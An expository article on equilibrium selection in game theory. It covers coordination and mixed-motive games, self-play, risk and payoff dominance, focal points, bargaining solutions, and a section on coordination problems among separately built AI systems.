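# Equilibrium selection and the missing optimum in games with partly shared interests

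## Zero-sum, common-interest and mixed-motive games

Game theory is the mathematical study of situations in which each participant's result depends on what the others do. A game consists of a set of players, the actions open to each of them, and their payoffs. A payoff is a number that measures how good an outcome is for a player, and each player has one for every possible outcome. Chess, an auction, and two cars meeting on a narrow road are all games in this sense.

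In a zero-sum game, the players' payoffs always add up to the same total, so one player's gain is a loss to others. Chess and two-player poker are zero-sum. In a common-interest game, all players receive the same payoff. Two approaching drivers, for example, either pass each other safely or crash. Most bargaining and politics are mixed-motive games, in which the players' interests partly agree and partly conflict. A general-sum game is any game whose payoffs need not add up to a constant, so the term covers both common-interest and mixed-motive games.

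In a two-player zero-sum game, a player can, in a precise sense, play perfectly without knowing anything about the opponent, and game-playing programs have made good use of this. It stops being true when the players share an interest or a third player joins. Small payoff tables are enough to show why.

### Policies, best responses and equilibria

A policy is a rule for what a player does, possibly at random, after every history the player can observe. "Always play rock" is a policy for rock-paper-scissors, and so is "play each of the three with probability 1/3". The table gives the payoffs of the player who chooses the row; the player who chooses the column receives the negative of that number.

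| | Rock | Paper | Scissors |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Rock** | 0 | −1 | 1 |
| **Paper** | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| **Scissors** | −1 | 1 | 0 |

A best response is a policy that earns a player the most, given what the others do. In rock-paper-scissors, the best response to someone who always plays rock is to always play paper. A Nash equilibrium is a set of policies, one for each player, in which each is a best response to the rest, so no player can gain by changing only their own policy. *Non-Cooperative Games* (Nash, 1951) proved that every game with finitely many players and actions has at least one Nash equilibrium if players may randomise. In rock-paper-scissors, the only equilibrium is for both players to choose each action with equal probability.

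A player's security level, or maximin value, is the highest payoff the player can guarantee whatever the others do. Each policy has a worst case, the lowest payoff the others could inflict on it, and the security level is the best of these worst cases. In rock-paper-scissors, the worst case is −1 for always playing rock and 0 for mixing the three moves evenly. No policy does better than the even mix, so the security level is 0.

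### What the minimax theorem guarantees

Write u(x, y) for the row player's expected payoff when the row player uses policy x and the column player uses policy y. In a two-player zero-sum game the column player wants this same number to be as low as possible. John von Neumann proved in 1928 that in every finite game of this kind

max over x of [min over y of u(x, y)] = min over y of [max over x of u(x, y)].

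The left side is the row player's security level, and the right side is the lowest payoff to which the column player can hold the row player. The left side cannot exceed the right, and von Neumann proved that they are equal. This common number, v, is the value of the game. A player therefore loses nothing by announcing a well-chosen mixed strategy in advance, as long as the random choices it produces stay secret.

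The equilibria of such a game all fit together. Suppose that (x, y) and (x′, y′) are both equilibria. At an equilibrium the row player cannot raise u by switching policy and the column player cannot lower it, a condition that *Zero-Sum Two-Person Games* writes as a pair of inequalities around a "saddle point". Applying it four times gives

u(x, y) ≤ u(x, y′) ≤ u(x′, y′) ≤ u(x′, y) ≤ u(x, y).

The first inequality in the chain holds because y is the column player's best reply to x, so switching to y′ cannot lower u. The second holds because x′ is the row player's best reply to y′, so x earns no more than x′ there. The third holds because y′ is the column player's best reply to x′, and the fourth because x is the row player's best reply to y. The chain begins and ends with the same number, so all of its terms are equal. Therefore x earns as much against y′ as x′ does, which is the most any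 row policy can earn there. Against x, y′ also pushes u as low as y does, and no column policy can push it lower, so (x, y′) is an equilibrium with the same value.

Nash called this property interchangeability, and called a game "solvable" only if its equilibria have it. The equilibria of two-player zero-sum games always do. They are exactly the pairs of policies that attain the two sides of von Neumann's equation, and *Complexity Theory, Game Theory, and Economics* (2018) gives the standard result that a computer can find one in polynomial time, meaning that the work grows manageably with the size of the payoff table. Two people can therefore each compute an equilibrium, using different software and without communicating, and their policies will still form an equilibrium when they play each other.

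In a two-player zero-sum game, an equilibrium policy guarantees at least the value of the game in expectation, whoever the opponent is. If the rules favour neither side, or the players swap sides, this means not losing in expectation, as Brown and Sandholm (2019) point out in their paper on the poker program Pluribus. The policy may still do worse against a particular opponent than another policy would. In rock-paper-scissors, the even mix earns 0 on average against a player who always shows rock, while paper would win every round. No single policy is a best response to every opponent, since the best response to rock is paper and the best response to scissors is rock. The guarantee is worth much more in poker, because opponents make mistakes that cost them money against an equilibrium policy even though the policy makes no attempt to exploit them. By Brown and Sandholm's account, the programs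 that had surpassed people at checkers, chess, Go and two-player poker by 2019 all came from attempts to approximate an equilibrium rather than from looking for the weaknesses of particular opponents.

### Two drivers, and a couple's evening out

Two drivers approach each other, and each chooses a side of the road. The first number in each cell is the row player's payoff and the second is the column player's. One of Nash's examples has these payoffs.

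| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| **Left** | 1, 1 | −10, −10 |
| **Right** | −10, −10 | 1, 1 |

Both driving on the left is an equilibrium, and so is both driving on the right. But if one driver follows the first equilibrium and the other follows the second, they collide. The proof above fails at its first step, which relies on the column player wanting u to be low, because here both drivers want it high. Their interests are identical, so conflict doesn't cause the failure. Left and right are conventions, which are ways to coordinate that work only if others follow them too.

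In a third equilibrium, each driver tosses a fair coin and both get −4.5 on average, so the equilibria do not share one value either. The coin toss also attains the security level, because it guarantees −4.5 on average whatever the other driver does, and no policy guarantees more. A common-interest game therefore still has a security level, but a driver can guarantee it here only by tossing a coin at every encounter.

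The battle of the sexes is the textbook mixed-motive game. Two people want to spend the evening together, but one prefers the opera and the other prefers the football, and they must choose without consulting each other.

| | Opera | Football |
|---|---|---|
| **Opera** | 2, 1 | 0, 0 |
| **Football** | 0, 0 | 1, 2 |

Going to the opera together is an equilibrium, and so is going to the football together. If each player follows the equilibrium he or she prefers, the row player sits alone at the opera, the column player sits alone at the football, and both get 0. Each player's policy belongs to an equilibrium, so the equilibrium condition does not rule out either policy on its own.

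This game too has an equilibrium with randomisation, which Garrido-Merchán (2026) works out in full in *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* Each player goes to his or her favourite event with probability 2/3. They miss each other five times in nine, and each earns 2/3 on average, less than either would get by giving way. The same player can therefore get 2, 1 or 2/3 in the same game, depending on which equilibrium the players reach.

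Playing safe does not improve on the mixed equilibrium. The row player's security level is also 2/3, but guaranteeing it requires choosing the opera with probability 1/3, the reverse of the equilibrium mix. If both players play safe, they earn 2/3 each, and either could double that by always going to his or her favourite event while the other kept playing safe. In a two-player zero-sum game, by contrast, any pair of safe policies is an equilibrium.

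In his 1951 paper, Nash already listed the driving game as "unsolvable", along with a mixed-motive game much like the battle of the sexes. He noted that in the mixed-motive game, "empirical tests show a tendency toward" one of the equilibria. The definition of equilibrium does not explain this tendency. Game theorists later proposed several rules for choosing among equilibria, but these rules can select different equilibria in the same game.

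### Adding players

Two-player zero-sum games don't have the equilibrium selection problem, but zero-sum games with three players can. Any general-sum game becomes zero-sum if we add a passive player whose payoff is minus the sum of everyone else's. If we add a bystander to the driving game who receives −2 when the cars pass and 20 when they crash, the payoffs in every cell add up to zero, but the drivers' problem is unchanged.

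*On zero-sum game formulation of non zero-sum game* (2018) develops a version of this construction for any number of players. It also appears in Guo and Rutkowski's *Arbitrage Pricing of Multi-Person Game Contingent Claims* (2014), where the issuer of a financial contract among several parties acts as the "dummy player" by absorbing whatever surplus or deficit the others leave. Brown and Sandholm conclude from the construction that finding an equilibrium of a zero-sum game with three or more players is at least as hard as finding one in a two-player general-sum game, for which nobody knows an efficient algorithm.

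Interchangeability can also fail when every player acts and every pair of players is in pure conflict. *Zero-sum Polymatrix Games*, by Cai, Candogan and colleagues, shows this with three players who each choose heads or tails. The first wins a point from the second if their choices match and loses one if they differ. The second plays the same game against the third, and the third against the first. All heads is an equilibrium, and so is all tails. But if the first player chooses tails and the others choose heads, the third player gets −2 and could have had 2 by switching to tails, so this combination of the two equilibria is not an equilibrium.

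With more than two players, an equilibrium policy also loses its guarantee against bad outcomes, because opponents can team up. *Guarantees for Self-Play in Multiplayer Games via Polymatrix Decomposability* (MacQueen and Wright, 2023) gives a three-player example in which two players can each attack the other or attack a third, who can either defend or relax. The two attacking each other while the third relaxes is an equilibrium. The third player loses nothing by relaxing, and if only one attacker switches to the third player, it gains nothing because it leaves itself open to attack by the other. But if both attackers switch together, both profit, and the third player loses to both by continuing to relax, when defending would have guaranteed it 0. An equilibrium only rules out profitable changes of policy by one player at a time, which is enough protection in a two-player zero-sum game because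 the opponent has nobody to team up with.

Diplomacy, a board game that researchers have often used to study these problems, has the same structure on a larger scale. Seven players move units around a map to capture supply centres, and a player wins by controlling a majority of them. If the winner gets one point, or the players in a draw share it, the game is zero-sum. But *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy*, by Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues, explains that a unit may support another player's unit, and much of the negotiation is about such support. Two players who cooperate can both gain at the expense of the other five. Different equilibria can have different pairs cooperating on different terms, and the rule that only one player wins does not make these equilibria compatible.

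### Self-play

Self-play is training in which an agent learns by playing against or alongside copies of itself. Brown and Sandholm describe how Pluribus learned this way. The program started by playing at random. After each simulated hand, it reviewed one player's decisions and calculated how much better or worse each alternative action would have done. It added these differences to a running total for each action, called the regret, and made actions with higher regret more likely in the next hand. It repeated this process with the updated policy, without using any record of human play.

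In two-player zero-sum games this is a sound way to find an equilibrium. Suppose that after many rounds neither copy could have gained more than a small amount ε per round by using one fixed policy throughout. Let a be the row player's average payoff per round. No row policy earns more than a + ε against the column player's average policy, so v is at most a + ε. No column policy can hold the row player's average policy below a − ε, because any gain to the column player from switching is an equal loss to the row player. The row player's average policy therefore guarantees at least v − 2ε against any opponent, including those it never met in training. The shortfall from v shrinks towards zero as the regret per round does.

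This holds for the average policy, but not always for the latest one. A learner that keeps switching to the best response to its own latest version will cycle from rock to paper to scissors forever. Cai, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *From Average-Iterate to Last-Iterate Convergence in Games*, note that a large class of standard learning rules cycles or even behaves chaotically while the average converges, and they give a general method for turning such a rule into one whose latest policy also converges. Garrido-Merchán considers it a plain error to report the final policy of a naive self-play run instead of the average.

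Because equilibrium strategies in two-player zero-sum games are interchangeable, policies from self-play runs that start from different random numbers are safe against each other even if they differ. This does not hold in a coordination game like the drivers'. MacQueen and Wright give the minimal case, with a payoff of 1 for matching and 0 otherwise. If one learner settles on the first action in self-play and another settles on the second, each earns the maximum with a copy of itself, but they earn nothing together. More training would only reinforce each learner's choice. Bakhtin and colleagues make the same point about games that involve cooperation with people, where even unlimited computing power does not guarantee that self-play will find a policy that works. By the time they wrote, experiments with Diplomacy and the cooperative card game Hanabi had shown self-play agents doing badly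 with unfamiliar partners.

Self-play can still succeed without a guarantee. Pluribus learned six-player poker by self-play and beat elite professionals, although the theorem does not apply to that game. MacQueen and Wright offer an explanation. Some many-player games nearly break down into separate two-player zero-sum contests, and if the equilibria of the whole game are also close to equilibria of each contest, then what an agent learns by self-play carries over to unfamiliar opponents. Their experiments on Leduc poker, a much smaller game, suggest that self-play ends up in a region where these conditions roughly hold. Players have little to gain by working together in poker, but a great deal to gain by it in Diplomacy.

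## Rules for choosing among several equilibria

Two drivers can avoid a collision by both keeping left or both keeping right, and equilibrium theory alone does not determine which they should choose. Game theorists have therefore looked for selection rules, which pick out one equilibrium in each game so that players who all apply the same rule reach the same equilibrium without consulting each other. van Damme (2002), in *Strategic Equilibrium*, traces the need for such rules to Nash's defence of his concept. Nash supposed that rational players can work out a unique prediction of how everyone will play, but a game with several equilibria does not supply one.

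### Payoff dominance and risk dominance

The standard test case is the stag hunt, which goes back to a passage in Rousseau. Two hunters each decide whether to hunt a stag, which requires both of them, or a hare, which either can catch alone.

| | Stag | Hare |
|---|---|---|
| **Stag** | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| **Hare** | 3, 0 | 3, 3 |

Both players hunting stag is an equilibrium, and so is both hunting hare. *A General Theory of Equilibrium Selection in Games* (Harsanyi and Selten, 1988) compares equilibria in two ways. One is payoff dominance, which holds when one equilibrium gives every player more than another. Stag payoff-dominates hare here because each player gets 4 instead of 3.

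Risk dominance depends on how much a player loses by switching alone. At the stag equilibrium, a hunter who switches to hare gets 3 instead of 4, a loss of 1. At the hare equilibrium, a hunter who switches to stag gets 0 instead of 3, a loss of 3. The risk-dominant equilibrium has the larger product of the two players' losses, which here is hare, because 3 × 3 is more than 1 × 1. The same result follows from the hunters' beliefs. If a hunter thinks the other will hunt stag with probability p, hunting stag yields 4p on average and hunting hare yields 3, so stag is the better choice only if p is above 3/4.

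Van Damme sets out four conditions that lead to multiplying the losses in games with two players and two actions. One is that the choice of equilibrium should depend only on which action is a best response to which beliefs. Payoff dominance violates this condition. Suppose a sponsor pays each hunter a bonus of 2 whenever the other one hunts hare. Neither hunter can affect his own bonus, so stag is still worth hunting only if he believes the other will hunt stag with probability above 3/4. But each hunter now gets 5 if both hunt hare and 4 if both hunt stag, so payoff dominance selects hare instead of stag.

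### The tracing procedure

For larger games, Harsanyi and Selten defined risk dominance by a process of reasoning called the tracing procedure. At the start, the players know that one of two equilibria is the solution but not which one. In the stag hunt, each hunter assigns some probability z to the other hunting stag, and hunts stag if z is above 3/4. The other hunter does not know z and treats every value from 0 to 1 as equally likely, so each begins by expecting the other to hunt stag with probability 1/4.

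The procedure then gradually shifts weight from these first expectations to what the players plan to do. At stage t, which runs from 0 to 1, a player's payoff is t times the payoff against the other's current plan plus (1 − t) times the payoff against the initial expectation. With an initial expectation of 1/4, stag has an expected payoff of 1 and hare has 3, so both hunters start with hare. Neither has a reason to change as t grows, so the procedure ends with both choosing hare.

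If the first hunter expects the other to choose stag with probability 0.9, and the second expects this with probability 0.5, they start with stag and hare respectively. The first hunter's payoff from stag is 3.6(1 − t), which falls below the 3 from hare at t = 1/6. The second's is 2 + 2t, which would reach 3 only at t = 1/2. The first hunter therefore switches first, and both finish at hare. With initial expectations of 1 and 0.7, the second hunter switches first, also at t = 1/6, and both finish at stag. If both would switch at the same t, the path splits, and Harsanyi and Selten add a small logarithmic term to the payoffs to handle such cases.

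A different argument supports the same answer for two hunters. Van Damme and Carlsson (1993), in *Equilibrium selection in stag hunt games*, let each hunter observe the value of a hare with a little error. On the scale used here, a hunter who thinks a hare is worth more than 4 will hunt hare whatever the other does. A hunter who sees a value just under 4 thinks there is about an even chance that the other saw a higher one, so he hunts hare too. Repeating this reasoning shows that hunters choose hare at any value above 2, and a mirror-image argument shows that they choose stag at any value below 2. With a hare worth 3, both hunt hare, however small the error.

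Suppose a third hunter joins, and catching the stag now takes all three. The stag is still worth 4 to each hunter, and a hare is worth h. Van Damme and Carlsson compare four methods that all give h = 2 as the dividing line for two hunters but disagree for three, because they differ in what each hunter assumes about the other two.

| Assumption about the other two hunters | All hunt stag if h is below |
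|---|---|
| They act as one, and are as likely to join as not | 2.00 |
| Each joins independently with probability 1 − h/4 (Harsanyi and Selten's risk dominance) | 1.53 |
| None, one or both join, with equal probability (small errors in observing h) | 1.33 |
| Each tosses a fair coin | 1.00 |

If a hare is worth 1.4, the first two methods select stag and the last two select hare. If three careful hunters each use a different method, at least one will hunt stag and at least one will hunt hare, so whoever hunts stag gets nothing. The assumed errors also affect which equilibria survive. In a variant where each hunter has a small independent chance of finding an unusually good hare, hunting stag can remain an equilibrium at values of h where the third method rules it out.

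### Which criterion comes first

In the two-person stag hunt, payoff dominance selects stag and risk dominance selects hare. Harsanyi and Selten gave priority to payoff dominance in their book, arguing that rational players can rely on each other to see where their common interest lies. According to van Damme, they admitted in the postscript that their arguments were not compelling. Risk dominance requires only individual reasoning about a partner whose choice is uncertain, but payoff dominance requires some form of collective rationality, and assuming that is close to assuming the result.

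Harsanyi later came to disagree with the order of the criteria in the book he had written with Selten. *A new theory of equilibrium selection for games with complete information* (Harsanyi, 1995) measures the strength of each player's incentive to use each strategy and selects the equilibrium with the highest resulting probability, without comparing payoffs between equilibria.

Robert Aumann argued that in some stag hunts the hunters cannot settle on an equilibrium by talking. His argument applies if a hare hunter gets 3 when the other hunts stag but only 2 when both hunt hare. Each hunter then wants the other to hunt stag whatever he himself plans to do, so he would say "I'll hunt stag" in either case, and the promise carries no information. In the table above, a hare hunter gets 3 whatever the other does, so he gains nothing by misleading him and Aumann's argument does not apply.

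*When Are Nash Equilibria Self-Enforcing* (Clark, Kay and Sefton, 1997) reports tests of both kinds of game on 160 subjects in Manchester, who played ten rounds, each against a new opponent. In half the sessions, both players first announced what they intended to do. Without announcements, pairs reached the better equilibrium 2% of the time in the game with a safe action and 5.5% in Aumann's kind of game. With announcements, the figures were 70% and 18.5%. Subjects promised the better action equally often in both games, but after both players had promised it, more than 96% carried it out in the game with a safe action and fewer than half did in Aumann's. In Aumann's game, announcements also raised the share of rounds that ended outside either equilibrium from 27% to 47%.

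Without communication, the subjects mostly behaved as risk dominance predicts, but non-binding promises could reverse this when nobody had a motive to lie. Neither risk dominance nor payoff dominance reliably describes how people choose, though. *Why Do Experimental Subjects Choose an Equilibrium which Is Neither Payoff Nor Risk Dominant?* reports a game in which one equilibrium was both payoff-dominant and risk-dominant, yet only half of the subjects chose the corresponding strategy.

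### Focal points

Harsanyi and Selten wanted the solution of a game to depend only on its mathematical structure. This is a severe handicap in the driving game, where nothing in the payoffs distinguishes left from right. A rule based only on payoffs must treat the two sides alike and recommend the third equilibrium, the coin toss, which has a payoff of −4.5. Agents trained to respect a game's known symmetries face the same restriction. In the battle of the sexes, symmetry also requires the mixed equilibrium, although both partners would do better attending either event together.

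Thomas Schelling showed in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960) how people can coordinate on one of several equilibria. He asked people in New Haven, Connecticut, where and when they would go to meet someone in New York if they had no prior arrangement. Most chose Grand Central Station, and nearly all chose noon. Schelling called such solutions focal points. They stand out because of things the payoff table omits, such as names, precedent, or a shared sense of what is obvious.

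Judith Mehta, Chris Starmer and Robert Sugden studied how people coordinate on salient answers in *The Nature of Salience* (1994). They put the same questions to two groups of about 90 people, asking them, for example, to name any year or any colour. The first group only had to give an answer, while members of the second earned money for giving the same answer as an unknown partner. The most popular year drew about 8% of answers in the first group, but 61% of the second group wrote 1990, the year of the experiment. The share who wrote the name John was 9% in the first group and 50% in the second.

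People trying to match seem to have looked for a rule that would single out one answer, such as "take the first number", and that their partner would also find. The pickers favoured blue and 7, but those trying to match most often chose red and 1. These answers fit badly with the simpler explanation that people pick whatever comes to mind, or what they expect to come to the other's mind. Looking for such a rule is itself a selection rule, but it relies on shared culture. A New Haven commuter's instinct to choose Grand Central would be little help to a visitor who knew only the Empire State Building.

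### Selection by history, and repeated games

Selection can also happen without anyone reasoning about it. Economists have long argued that competition drives out firms that fail to maximise profits, and Mailath (1998) examines whether a similar evolutionary argument can justify equilibrium. In 1993 Michihiro Kandori, George Mailath and Rafael Rob, and separately Peyton Young, applied the idea to the choice between equilibria.

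Suppose 100 hunters meet in pairs over many periods. Each usually chooses the best response to what the population did in the previous period, but with a small probability ε acts at random. If everyone hunts hare, about 75 hunters must switch to stag in the same period before stag becomes the better choice, which has a probability of the order of ε⁷⁵. If everyone hunts stag, only about 25 must switch to make hare the better choice, and the probability is of the order of ε²⁵. As ε shrinks, the population therefore spends nearly all its time hunting hare, and this equilibrium is called stochastically stable. In games with two players and two actions like this one, the stochastically stable equilibrium is the risk-dominant one.

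The result concerns the very long run. When ε is small, twenty-five simultaneous mistakes are so unlikely that a population that starts with stag may stay there for longer than anyone will observe. Van Damme cites work by Glenn Ellison, however, in which players who deal mainly with their neighbours can shift much faster. The result also depends on how people make mistakes. James Bergin and Barton Lipman showed in 1996 that if the error rate may vary with the current state of play, a suitable choice of error rates can make any strict equilibrium the stable one. For instance, if hunters experiment more when they are poorly fed, they will leave hare more readily than stag.

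Repeating a game between the same two players greatly increases the number of equilibria. The folk theorem covers games that patient players repeat without a known end. Roughly, any average payoffs that the game can produce and that give each player more than his or her security level result from some equilibrium. The players follow a sequence of actions that yields those averages, and if one deviates, the other punishes the deviation for long enough to make it unprofitable.

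Jesse Clifton, a researcher at the Center on Long-Term Risk, illustrates this with a lopsided game of chicken in *Equilibrium and prior selection problems in multipolar deployment* (2020). If player 1 yields, player 1 gets −1.5 and player 2 gets 2. If player 2 yields, they get 5 and −1 respectively. If neither yields, both do badly. Taking turns gives them averages of 1.75 and 0.5. If player 1 instead yields twelve times for every seven times player 2 yields, each averages about 0.9. Both arrangements can be equilibria, and both are arguably fair. But if each player enforces a different one, each will see the other as cheating and punish them for it.

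### Two fair ways to split a dollar

Well-justified selection rules can conflict, as a bargaining game shows. Two players each demand a share of a dollar. If the demands add up to a dollar or less, each player gets the share demanded; otherwise both get nothing. Every pair of demands that adds up to exactly one dollar is an equilibrium. Suppose that the first player's utility from a share x is x, and the second's from the remaining 1 − x is √(1 − x). The second player values each additional cent less than the last, and so dislikes risk.

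Nash proposed the division that maximises the product of the players' gains. Here that product is x√(1 − x), which is greatest at x = 2/3, or 0.667. He derived the rule from the conditions that the solution should waste nothing, treat players in identical positions alike, and not depend on the units of utility, and that removing options the players would not have chosen should not change it. In 1975 Ehud Kalai and Meir Smorodinsky replaced this last condition with the requirement that a player should not end up with less when the options improve in that player's favour. Their solution gives both players the same fraction of the most they could get. Each could get a utility of at most 1, so x = √(1 − x), which gives x = 0.618.

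If the first player follows Nash's rule and demands 0.667 of the dollar, while the second follows Kalai and Smorodinsky's and demands 0.382, the demands add up to 1.049 and both get nothing. If they swap rules, they demand 0.618 and 0.333, and about five cents go unclaimed. Other rules differ more, since splitting the money equally gives the first player 0.5 and maximising the sum of the two utilities gives 0.75.

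Disagreements of this kind can arise even when both players value money in proportion to its amount. Suppose the first player has an outside option of 0.36. Nash's rule, with this option as the fallback, gives that player 0.68. The formula that van Damme reports for Harsanyi and Selten's theory gives the first player the larger of one half and the square root of the outside option, which is 0.60 here.

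Nash had a second argument for his rule. If the players are slightly unsure how much there is to divide, only the division with the largest product survives as the uncertainty vanishes. This makes the rule a prediction about bargainers in a particular situation rather than a standard of fairness. In an interview with d'Aspremont and Hammond (2021), in *John C. Harsanyi*, Harsanyi said that bargaining depends on the relative power of the parties and that reading Nash's solution as a doctrine of fairness was a misunderstanding. Two negotiators may therefore apply different rules without either making an error, because one is estimating what their counterpart will concede and the other is working out what would be fair.

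### AI systems built separately

Clifton's post applies these problems to AI systems that different developers build and deploy. He treats the developers as players whose moves are the systems they release. He wants the outcome to be good by a measure that all the developers accept, and he wants no developer to gain by deploying a different system. Even developers who agree on the measure can fail, because many combinations of systems may score well on it. Two teams could each train agents that treat each other fairly, but the two groups could still do badly when they interact. Testing each group separately would not reveal the problem.

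Clifton adds a second problem, the selection of priors, which are the probabilities that agents assign before they see evidence. Standard theory handles private information by assuming that the players share a prior, but systems from separate developers need not. In Clifton's example, one player threatens another. Suppose the target loses 4 by giving in and 10 if the threat is carried out. The target should give in if the probability that the threatener is committed is above 0.4. If the target puts this probability at 0.3 but the threatener believes the target puts it at 0.5, the threatener will commit, expecting the target to give in. The target will refuse, and the threatener will carry out the threat, which is the worst result for both. With a shared prior, the threatener would have foreseen the refusal.

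Clifton lists remedies that require different amounts of cooperation between developers. They could build a single system together, or agree on a complete set of systems that are in a good equilibrium with one another. Failing that, they could agree only on procedures for choosing among equilibria and forming a common prior in high-stakes encounters. For the prior, Clifton suggests that the developers agree in advance on a measure of how well a prior fits the evidence both sides have seen, and use the prior that fits best. Averaging the probabilities that the systems report would not work, because the target in the example would understate its belief in the threat. Clifton leaves open how a system should decide when to invoke these procedures.

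In the discussion below the post, Rohin Shah, who wrote the *Alignment Newsletter*, objected to the framing because he saw both problems as cases of a simpler one, that an agent does not know who its partner is. He worried that talk of priors and equilibria would encourage solutions that depend on perfectly optimal agents and fail with real ones. He also asked why developers who could coordinate so fully would deploy two systems instead of one. He doubted that any equilibrium would necessarily optimise a simple measure of joint welfare, because the agents must also be ready to punish.

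Commenters in the thread defended having several systems because a single one concentrates power and creates a single point of failure. Developers might also be able to agree on a few matters but not on every situation their systems could meet. Clifton answered Shah's complaint about optimality by saying that he knew of no good notion of it that is independent of the other players, which is why the selection problem exists. Their positions are closer than they sound, since Shah's framing directs effort towards agents that cope with unknown partners and Clifton's towards agreements that make those partners more predictable. A developer who cannot get an agreement needs agents that can cope without one, but the threat example shows what an agreement could prevent.

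### Can one rule be uniquely rational?

Harsanyi and Selten hoped for a rule that rationality alone would dictate, so that players could rely on it without prior agreement. We can see the difficulty in the dollar game by letting each player choose between Nash's rule and Kalai and Smorodinsky's, and writing down the resulting utilities.

| | Second uses Nash | Second uses Kalai–Smorodinsky |
|---|---|---|
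| **First uses Nash** | 0.667, 0.577 | 0, 0 |
| **First uses Kalai–Smorodinsky** | 0.618, 0.577 | 0.618, 0.618 |

This is another game with two equilibria, and the players disagree about which is better. In one, both use Nash's rule, and in the other, both use the alternative rule. Payoff dominance cannot select between them, since neither is better for both players. Risk dominance narrowly favours Nash's rule, with a product of losses of 0.028 against 0.025. But as van Damme and Carlsson note, Harsanyi and Selten deliberately designed risk dominance to reproduce Nash's bargaining solution. It is therefore hardly independent support for Nash's rule, and a player who doubts the rule has the same grounds for doubting risk dominance.

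Van Damme's survey ends with a theorem by Henk Norde and colleagues that makes the difficulty more general. If some players commit to their part of a solution, it seems reasonable to require that the others' part still be the solution of the smaller game that remains. Norde and colleagues proved that Nash equilibrium, with all its multiplicity, is the only solution concept that meets this requirement, gives an answer in every game, and has a lone player maximise his or her payoff. Any equilibrium of a game can be part of the only equilibrium of some larger game, so a rule that discards it in the smaller game violates the requirement. One can keep a selection rule by giving up the requirement, but then the choice of equilibrium does not follow from rationality.

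Unlike a selection rule, a belief about what the other player will do can be correct or incorrect. A hunter with good evidence that four out of five potential partners hunt stag should hunt stag, even if he thinks risk dominance is the better theory. If the figure is seven out of ten, he should hunt hare, even if he prefers payoff dominance. A selection rule is useful to him as evidence of what the other hunter will do, and it is good evidence only if the other hunter is likely to use it. Ratings that score players at a chosen equilibrium also depend on agreement about the selection rule.

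## Why no policy is best against every opponent

A player who meets a stranger has no evidence about how the stranger will play. The natural plan is to watch and adapt, but this can fail because the player's first move may change how the stranger behaves for the rest of the game.

### Two opponents and one first move

In the prisoner's dilemma, two players each choose whether to cooperate or defect.

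| | Cooperate | Defect |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **Defect** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

In a single round, defecting pays more whatever the other player does, but both players prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection. Suppose they play forever and care only about their average payoff per round in the long run, so that the payoff from any one round makes no difference. A player may face either of two opponents:

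- A cooperates until the other player defects, and from then on defects forever.
- B also cooperates in the first round. If the other player defected in that round, B goes on cooperating forever. If the other player cooperated, B defects forever.

Always cooperating is the best response to A and earns 3. After even one defection, a player can get at most 1 from A. Always defecting is the best response to B and earns 5, while a player who cooperates first can get at most 1. The player must choose its first move before seeing the opponent's, and A and B make the same first move. They behave differently from the second round on, so the player can soon tell which one it faces, but it can no longer change its own first move.

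Randomising the first move reduces the worst-case loss but does not eliminate it. Suppose a player cooperates first with probability p and plays as well as possible afterwards. Against A, the player earns 3 per round with probability p and 1 otherwise, which averages 2 − 2p less than the best response. Against B, the player earns 1 with probability p and 5 otherwise, which averages 4p less. The larger of these losses is smallest when they are equal, at p = 1/3. The player then loses an average of 4/3 per round against either opponent, earning 5/3 instead of 3 against A and 11/3 instead of 5 against B. Greater skill cannot reduce this loss, because the calculation already assumes perfect play from the second round on.

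The better first move depends on how likely each opponent is. If the opponent is A with probability q, cooperating first earns 1 + 2q on average and defecting first earns 5 − 4q, so cooperating is better only if q is above 2/3. But the rules of the game don't specify q. Always defecting doesn't solve the problem either. It guarantees the security level of 1, but it earns only 1 from A, who would have cooperated forever.

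B is an unusual opponent, but one like it could arise in practice. A University of Southampton team won a prisoner's dilemma tournament in 2004 with programs that used an unusual opening to recognise each other. Loftin and Oliehoek (2022), in *On the Impossibility of Learning to Cooperate with Adaptive Partner Strategies*, build a similar pair of unforgiving partners. They concede that such partners may seem unrealistic where people want to cooperate, but an agent might well switch to a safe policy if its partner's first moves are not what it expected.

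### Two kinds of regret

Regret, the shortfall from what some alternative would have earned, depends on how one assumes the opponent would have behaved under that alternative. Ordinary regret, also known as external regret, holds the opponent's actual moves fixed. If a and b are the moves that the player and the opponent made in each round, it is

max over e of [average over rounds of u(e, b) − u(a, b)],

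where e is a single action that the player could have used throughout. Loftin and Oliehoek work instead with adaptive regret, which counts how the opponent would have reacted. It compares the player's long-run average with the average that e would have earned if the player had used it from the first round against the same opponent. The table shows both measures for two policies against opponent A.

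| Policy against A | Average payoff | Ordinary regret | Adaptive regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always cooperate | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Always defect | 1 | 0 | 2 |

The two measures rank the policies in opposite order. If the player always cooperates, A cooperates in every round, and against those moves defecting would have earned 5. If the player always defects, A defects from the second round on, and against those moves no other choice beats defecting.

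Ordinary regret holds the opponent's moves fixed, so in this game each round of cooperation earns at least 1 less than defecting would, whoever the opponent is. A learner whose ordinary regret shrinks to zero must therefore defect in nearly every round, and so will never keep A's cooperation. In a two-player zero-sum game, by contrast, low ordinary regret lets self-play find an equilibrium.

### Learning to predict an opponent

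Economists have long hoped that players who cannot deduce an equilibrium might still learn one. The best-known positive result is in Kalai and Lehrer's *Rational Learning Leads to Nash Equilibrium* (1993). Two players repeat a game forever and value future payoffs less than present ones. Each knows his or her own payoffs and assigns probabilities to the other's possible policies. Each plays a best response to these beliefs and updates them by Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising probabilities given evidence. Kalai and Lehrer require the beliefs to contain a "grain of truth", meaning that each player gives positive probability to the other's actual policy. The players then eventually predict each other's play accurately, and their play approaches that of a Nash equilibrium of the repeated game.

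A simple case shows why the predictions improve. Suppose the opponent's policy is deterministic and the player initially gave it a probability of 1%. The player's initial belief then gave the opponent's moves so far a combined probability of at least 1%, because the true policy alone contributes that much. This probability at least halves each time the player gives a probability of one half or less to the move the opponent then makes. Seven such rounds would bring it to 1/128 or less, which is below 1%, so the player can do this at most six times, even in an endless game.

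Players who predict each other's play accurately may still not be in equilibrium, because they can be wrong about what would happen after moves that neither of them makes. Kalai and Lehrer therefore construct an equilibrium that produces nearly the same play. They change the policies only at histories that play never reaches, so that the policies there match what the players believe would happen.

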